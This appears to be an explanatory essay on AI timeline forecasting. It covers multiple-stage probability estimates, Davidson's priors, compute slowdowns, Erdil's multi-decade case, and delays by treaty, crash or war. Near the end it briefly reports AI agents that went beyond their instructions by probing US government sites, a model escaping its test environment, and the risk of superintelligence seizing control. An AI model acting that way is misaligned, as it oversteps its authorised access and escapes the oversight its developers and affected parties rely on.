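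Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that the list includes wars and depressions that might stop progress but no surprises that might speed it up. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early superintelligence that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting progress back on schedule, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The chance of transformative AGI then rises from 0.4% to over 14%. Ngo conceded that if progress would otherwise fall short by decades, speeding it up enough is harder than derailing it. But even a 1% chance for each surprise would raise the estimate to about 3%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include them.

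Ngo also noted that the estimate for a war over Taiwan did not seem to assume that the earlier steps had already happened. Such a war could stop AI because Taiwan makes most advanced chips, but the fifth step already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders agreed that the estimate might be too closely tied to where companies make chips today.

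He thought the biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. He expected that even AGI that matched human workers in ability and cost wouldn't change much at first, because companies could already hire millions more clever people and choose not to. If AI speeds up its own development more than he expected, one success makes the following steps easier, and their conditional probabilities should be much higher.

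Participants in the same discussion had very different values of q. One thought the algorithms of 2023 would probably be enough for AGI with about 10^50 operations of training, and gave one plan an 80% chance. Sanders gave that plan essentially no chance on the first try. Nobody can test this, since a computer that powerful is physically impossible, but the disagreement shows that people can look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions about whether any new idea is needed.

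### How a long chain goes wrong

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky named the habit of dividing an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities until the event looks impossible. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

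Silver's 2% may have been reasonable at the time. The encyclopedia-style entry *multiple stage fallacy* argues that his clearer mistake was underestimating the odds of passing the last two stages, because a candidate who had got that far would have turned out to be much stronger than he thought. Even if the last two stages deserved 74% together, a total of 1.6% would still be right if the first four had a combined chance of about 2%, instead of the 6% that Silver's figures implied.

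It is easy to underestimate how much one success should change the odds of the next. Suppose there are two possibilities, each with a 50% chance. If AI is easy, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Before anyone tries, every step looks like a coin toss, and multiplying gives 0.5^5, or 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%.

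The first success makes it 90% likely that AI is easy, so the second step has an 82% chance of success rather than 50%. Each later step has about a 90% chance.

The waiting-time model needs the same correction, because nobody knows the average wait. Suppose the average is the same for every breakthrough on the list and is equally likely to be 3⅓ or 30 years. Five breakthroughs in sequence then have a 23% chance of arriving within 15 years, compared with 2% if we know that the average is 10 years. Over 30 years the chance is 47% instead of 18%. For someone who is unsure how fast ideas come, the table of waiting times therefore understates the chance of completing a long list.

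People also avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, but if each step should be 98%, the combined probability is 82%. Yudkowsky noted that warnings about overconfidence can make people avoid extreme probabilities even more. In Trump's case, the probabilities for the last two stages should have been something like 90% and 80%, which would have sounded reckless without a prediction market to support them.

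Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defended the method, replying that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had passed a threshold he set in advance. He argued that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, also defended it, saying that the project's best forecasters used the method all the time.

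*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is making an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen. If ten independent routes to AGI are each given a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each deserves only 2%, that probability falls to 18%. Ngo's three surprises are open to this objection, although he offered them to show how sensitive the original estimate was, not as a forecast.

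Kaufman's method of reasoning in stages is useful for finding out which steps a forecast depends on. In the ten-step estimate, for example, it shows that missing algorithms matter little. Yudkowsky, who said he had never reasoned in stages, went too far in advising others not to. But the final probability from multiplying the stages together deserves much less trust than the individual judgements.

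### Forecasting without a list

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the probability of AGI without listing the breakthroughs it requires. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually considered to have begun, who received only annual reports on how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether anyone had built AGI. He then asked what that person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

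His starting point was a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as an attempt, the 64 failures by 2020 give a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of the next 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

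which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The trouble is that the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its very first year. Davidson replaced that figure with one based on comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He settled on 1/300 for the first year, with a plausible range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. After n failures, the chance in the next year is then 1/(300 + n), and the chance within the next m years works out as

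m / (299 + n + m).

For n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%.

However, calendar years may be the wrong thing to count because AI research is growing so fast. If each attempt is instead defined as a certain percentage increase in the total amount of research ever done, the 16 years contain more attempts and the estimate rises to 8%. If it is defined as an increase in the computing power used for the largest systems, the estimate is 15%. Davidson gave most of his weight to these three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall figure was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave figures from 1% to 18%.

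He also tried versions in which AGI requires several achievements, some of them in sequence. These versions lower the probability of success in the field's first decades but hardly change the probability for 2036, because the model doesn't assume that every achievement was still missing in 2020. The table of waiting times assumes that none of the breakthroughs it counts has been made, so today it applies only to those still missing.

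Davidson deliberately excluded everything people know about AI itself from the 8% figure. A forecaster who used only Davidson's inputs would give the same probability whether AI could barely recognise a cat or was proving famous conjectures. Davidson intended the figure as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence, and it would be a mistake to quote it in 2026 as a forecast. Extending the calendar-year version to the end of 2026 gives 4% by 2041 and 8% by 2056. Someone who now expects AGI within a few years must therefore rely almost entirely on what recent systems can do and how fast they are improving.

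### What years without success show

Davidson's model also implies that the long wait for AGI should have discouraged people only slightly. Sixty-four years without success reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. In this framework, someone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

How a forecast should change as years pass without AGI depends on what the forecaster was unsure about. If one breakthrough is missing and its average wait is known to be 10 years, the average remaining wait is still 10 years after 50 years of failure. If five such breakthroughs must happen in sequence and nobody can see which have happened, the expected wait is 50 years at the start but only about 20 more after 50 years without AGI, because some of the five have probably happened. But if the average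 wait is unknown, every year of failure is evidence that it is long.

A forecaster may also doubt that the thing is possible at all. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, an online discussion from November 2011, participants compared this to looking through drawers for something that might not be there. Suppose a letter has a 90% chance of being in a desk with 100 drawers, and the first 50 are empty. The chance that it is in the desk is now

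0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 82%.

After 90 empty drawers, the probability is still 47%. Failed predictions of AI in past decades should therefore reduce people's confidence only a little, unless they had put most of their probability on those decades.

One participant then replaced the drawers with a series of breakthroughs. The table assumes a 90% chance that AI is possible and an average total wait of 50 years, starting in 2000.

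| No AI by | Chance that AI is possible, one breakthrough | Chance that AI is possible, five in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 88% | 90% |
| 2030 | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 69% | 61% |
| 2099 | 55% | 22% |
| 2150 | 30% | 0.8% |

The longer list of breakthroughs loses credibility faster after 2050 because the total of several waits is more predictable than a single wait of the same average length. A project with several steps that should take about 50 years and has taken 150 has probably gone wrong, whereas a single discovery that depends on luck may just be late. For the same reason, people who give a narrow range of dates have to change their minds more when those dates pass.

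The number of breakthroughs that have arrived is better evidence about AGI's date than the number of years that have passed. Suppose the five breakthroughs on the list have an average wait of either 3⅓ or 30 years, each equally likely. If exactly three arrive in the first ten years, the shorter average becomes 98% likely, because three arrivals have a 22% chance at the fast rate and only a 0.4% chance at the slow one. If none arrive, the longer average becomes about 94% likely. AGI has not arrived in either case, but the forecasts should be very different.

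This works only if people write down in advance what would count as each breakthrough. They should also check whether AI is progressing without the breakthroughs on the list. Someone who listed a theory of logical uncertainty in 2010 could have crossed it off in 2016, when logical induction provided one in principle. But AI later proved famous theorems without any known use of logical induction. That should have raised q, the chance that AI can do without the other items too.

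## What would have to happen for the Singularity to be 15 to 30 years away?

Even if no theory is missing, the Singularity could still be delayed until the 2040s or 2050s. Slower growth in computing power or an enforced international agreement could each delay superintelligence by a decade or more. A financial crash or a regional war would probably delay it by a few years. Because physical work is slow, the effects of superintelligence on the world would also take longer to appear, but this would mostly not delay superintelligence itself.

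A Singularity 15 to 30 years away would fall between late 2041 and late 2056. How much delay that requires depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If it would otherwise arrive at the end of 2030 and immediately cause a Singularity, it would have to be delayed by at least 11 years but no more than 26. If it would otherwise arrive at the end of 2037, a four-year delay would be enough.

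### Slower growth in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed a little more since then, but this further slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading AI companies have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the world's AI computing power within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's.

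Money is probably the tightest limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year means multiplying annual spending by about 1.9 (2.5/1.3). At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to nearly $14 trillion in 2031. That is more than a tenth of today's world output, and only an economy that AI had already transformed could afford it.

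AI spending is already straining companies' finances. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing power is close to $40 billion a year and has been quadrupling annually, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years of growth at that rate would take it to $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what the whole industry now spends on chips and data centres.

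Construction takes time too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five years for Hyperion, a Meta data centre that will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the shortage in 2025 was in memory and in the advanced packaging that connects the parts of a chip, not in processors. Manufacturers can fix such a shortage in a few years by building more capacity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that chips, energy, data and investment can all keep growing on trend until 2030, though it lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons they might not.

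Suppose, then, that spending stops growing. Chips still improve by 30% a year, so the computing power sold grows 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert this into a delay. They measure progress by AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. Slower growth in computing power affects it twice, because companies can't enlarge their training runs as quickly and researchers can't run as many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Under their assumptions the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, with both rates in logarithms:

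new pace / old pace = ln 1.3 / ln 2.5 = 0.26 / 0.92 ≈ 0.29.

Each year's worth of progress would therefore take about three and a half years.

| Time to a milestone at the present pace | If growth drops now | If growth drops after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | 10.5 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 17 years | 10 years |
| 8 years | 28 years | 20 years |
| 10 years | 35 years | 27 years |

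If growth dropped today, milestones now 4.3 to 8.6 years away would instead be 15 to 30 years away. If it dropped at the end of 2029, superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived at the end of 2030 would be delayed only until the middle of 2033.

These figures apply the growth of the whole chip market to a single company. A company whose computing power had been quadrupling would slow down more, to a little under a fifth of its old pace (ln 1.3 / ln 4). But the slowdown would be gradual, since companies would keep the chips they already had. If yearly purchases grew only 1.3-fold from now on, the total stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second.

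Whitfill and his co-authors applied their rule to OpenAI's spending plans, which slow down around 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which the computing power used for training grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the past six years of scaling would then take 20 to 25 years. Companies would also have no new natural text to train on.

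The weak point is the assumption that more research labour, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of computing power. This assumption rules out a software explosion from the start. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that larger training runs lengthened the time horizon at a fairly steady rate, with some levelling off at the top. That supports the link between training and ability, but it doesn't test whether better algorithms require ever more computing power. METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against the rule, because progress there roughly doubled and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

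So a freeze in spending would delay superintelligence itself. The delay would be a decade or more if the freeze came soon and AI research continued to depend on chips as much as it did up to 2025. The freeze would matter much less if AI took over the research first. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to do so in 2027, when most of the money for the next data centres will already have been committed.

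### Work that faster thinking doesn't shorten

Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, has made the most detailed case that the wait will last decades even if no new theory is needed. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home, and a 30% chance of this happening within 10 years.

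He began with revenue. Americans in jobs that can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year, and he put the worldwide figure at around $20 trillion. If AI did all that work, the AI industry's revenue should be roughly that large. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but growth that fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then the growth rate fell about tenfold.

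His second argument compares chips with brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks like compiling a research report from the web. Erdil expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution has made people good at. AI would then need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. At 10^15 operations per second each, the world's 8 billion brains perform about 10^25. In 20 years, on present trends, a dollar should buy 3 × 10^20 operations, so $10 trillion a year would buy

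3 × 10^20 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 per second,

roughly ten times what all the brains can do.

He also doubted that AI research would be automated long before other office work, because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and judging results. Without that head start, AI can't speed up its own development until it has already spread through much of the economy.

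The revenue argument is now weaker in one respect, because revenue has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. That is only about 0.2% of $20 trillion, but at the tenfold yearly growth Anthropic had in 2025, it would reach $20 trillion in under three years. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine. The actual time depends on when growth slows, and we can't tell that from the revenue figures. The argument also has a logical gap, because a company could use AI researchers to build a superintelligence without ever renting them out.

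The wider economy has changed much less. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is an ordinary rate of growth. The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". These figures fit Erdil's expectation that AI will take a long time to automate most work, but we can learn little from them about progress inside an AI company.

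Erdil has since moved his dates earlier. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median in an earlier podcast for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060, and his colleague Matthew Barnett's as 2035–2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for "full automation" is now 2040. If that means remote work, his date has moved about five years earlier in 19 months, and if it also includes physical work, it has moved further. He gives a software explosion a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot.

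A median of 2040 falls just before the 15-to-30-year window. But Erdil thinks explosive growth would follow broad automation, as revenue from AI paid for more chips and factories, and some of that would take years. His is therefore one of the few current views that naturally lead to a Singularity in the 2040s.

Physical work could also slow progress after superintelligence arrives. Suppose a new technology takes ten years to develop, with six spent on thinking and four on waiting for tests, construction and permits. An AI that thought instantly would save only the six years, making development two and a half times as fast. Parallel tests and better simulations would help, but a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years would still take five years.

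Factories have the same problem. If machines needed two years to double the world's industrial capacity, about as long as it takes to upgrade a chip factory, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, or ten if each doubling took one year. But technology might well advance too fast for people to follow long before industry had grown that much, and new software needs no factory. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, physical limits alone could delay the Singularity until 2041 only by keeping most technology at a manageable pace for 11 years in every country. Regulators could hold medicine or nuclear power to such a pace in one country, but they seem unlikely to do it everywhere when some governments are eager to get ahead. A delay of a few years seems more likely than a decade. During those years the superintelligence would already exist, along with any danger that it might seize control.

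### Delay by agreement

People could also decide to delay superintelligence. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for doing this that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they have to act together because American officials in the scenario believe China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone.

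Under the deal described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the two governments stop improvements in AI software around 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, and let AI become more capable mainly through more computing power. Companies may still look for new algorithms, but they must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Each country keeps its data centres where the other can destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the other side keeps sending them encrypted permission.

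The plan delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent upheaval. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Some people living through that would probably say the Singularity had come, even though machines would not yet be far more intelligent than humans.

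Forethought worries about what happens if the deal breaks down. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). A country that cheated might finish before the other had decided what to do, particularly as the other would lose its own data centres too if it carried out the threat. Forethought leans towards restricting chips at first and letting software improve slowly, since it is easier to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them.

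Even if Plan A worked perfectly, its 2040 date would fall more than a year before the window opens. A stricter version might reach the window. One commenter on the announcement guessed that limiting computing power tightly would add 15 to 30 years "on its own". Counted from 2030, that gives 2045 to 2060, but the commenter gave no calculation. Another commenter objected that as long as researchers could share ideas freely, somebody would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware.

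The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict both. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips, and ban research towards superintelligence. The treaty would last until AI could be developed without the dangers that prompted it. An agreement like this could delay the Singularity until 15 to 30 years from now, or well beyond that. But it would have to survive several changes of government in many countries, and ideas are much harder to monitor than chips.

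Companies and governments have so far acted on a different scale. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to need more. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported in August that the company was moving resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

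The September halt lasted 11 days. Moving a date from the end of 2030 to the end of 2041 would take 365 halts of that length, and only if they delayed every other company equally. If a company that is six months ahead stops for a year, its nearest rival catches up after six months and the frontier starts moving again. The safeguards that OpenAI added during the halt may prove more important than the lost time.

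The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. In the same week as the halt, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety, which is at least the kind of contact a treaty would have to start from. But Condon reports that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes", on the grounds that the United States was far ahead of China and should stay there. For an agreement to last until the 15-to-30-year window, that attitude would have to change completely, and soon. If AI can do all AI research by 2028, the two governments have less time to negotiate than they would normally spend on an arms treaty.

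### War and financial collapse

A financial crash would work mainly through the supply of chips. Suppose investors lost confidence, spending on AI chips fell by half, and it stayed there for five years. Chips would still improve by 30% a year, so after five years companies would be buying

0.5 × 1.3^5 = 1.9 times

as much computing power a year as they buy today. At the present rate of growth they would reach that in eight months. The crash would therefore cost a little over four years, if growth then returned to its old rate and progress followed the supply of chips. It would turn 2030 into 2034 or 2035, which is nowhere near the window, though it would just carry a forecast of late 2037 into it.

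The real delay might well be shorter, because chips keep working after their owners go bankrupt, and whoever bought them cheaply could use them for research. The dot-com crash ruined many companies and slowed the growth of the internet's revenue for good, but people kept building the internet. A crash would postpone superintelligence by a decade only if it permanently convinced investors that large training runs are unprofitable. This is hard to imagine while AI companies' revenues are multiplying, but it would be more plausible if those revenues stalled for a couple of years while loans were still due.

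War could do more damage, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. If a war destroyed its factories, other countries could easily need five to ten years to replace them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs the most important factories, took more than three years to get its first one in Arizona from groundbreaking to volume production, and it had experienced engineers and suppliers that a war might scatter. If progress depends on new chips, superintelligence would be delayed by about as long as the rebuilding takes. But existing chips would keep running, so the delay could be close to nothing if AI had already taken over the research and could keep improving the software.

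But war could also speed AI up, because governments at war spend heavily on technology that might help them win. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, and probably no government would have paid for the bomb so quickly in peacetime. A government that expected superintelligence to decide a war would have strong reasons to take over the surviving data centres and drop any precautions the companies had been taking. Only a catastrophe on the scale of a large nuclear war, destroying power grids and universities as well as chip factories, would reliably delay superintelligence by decades.
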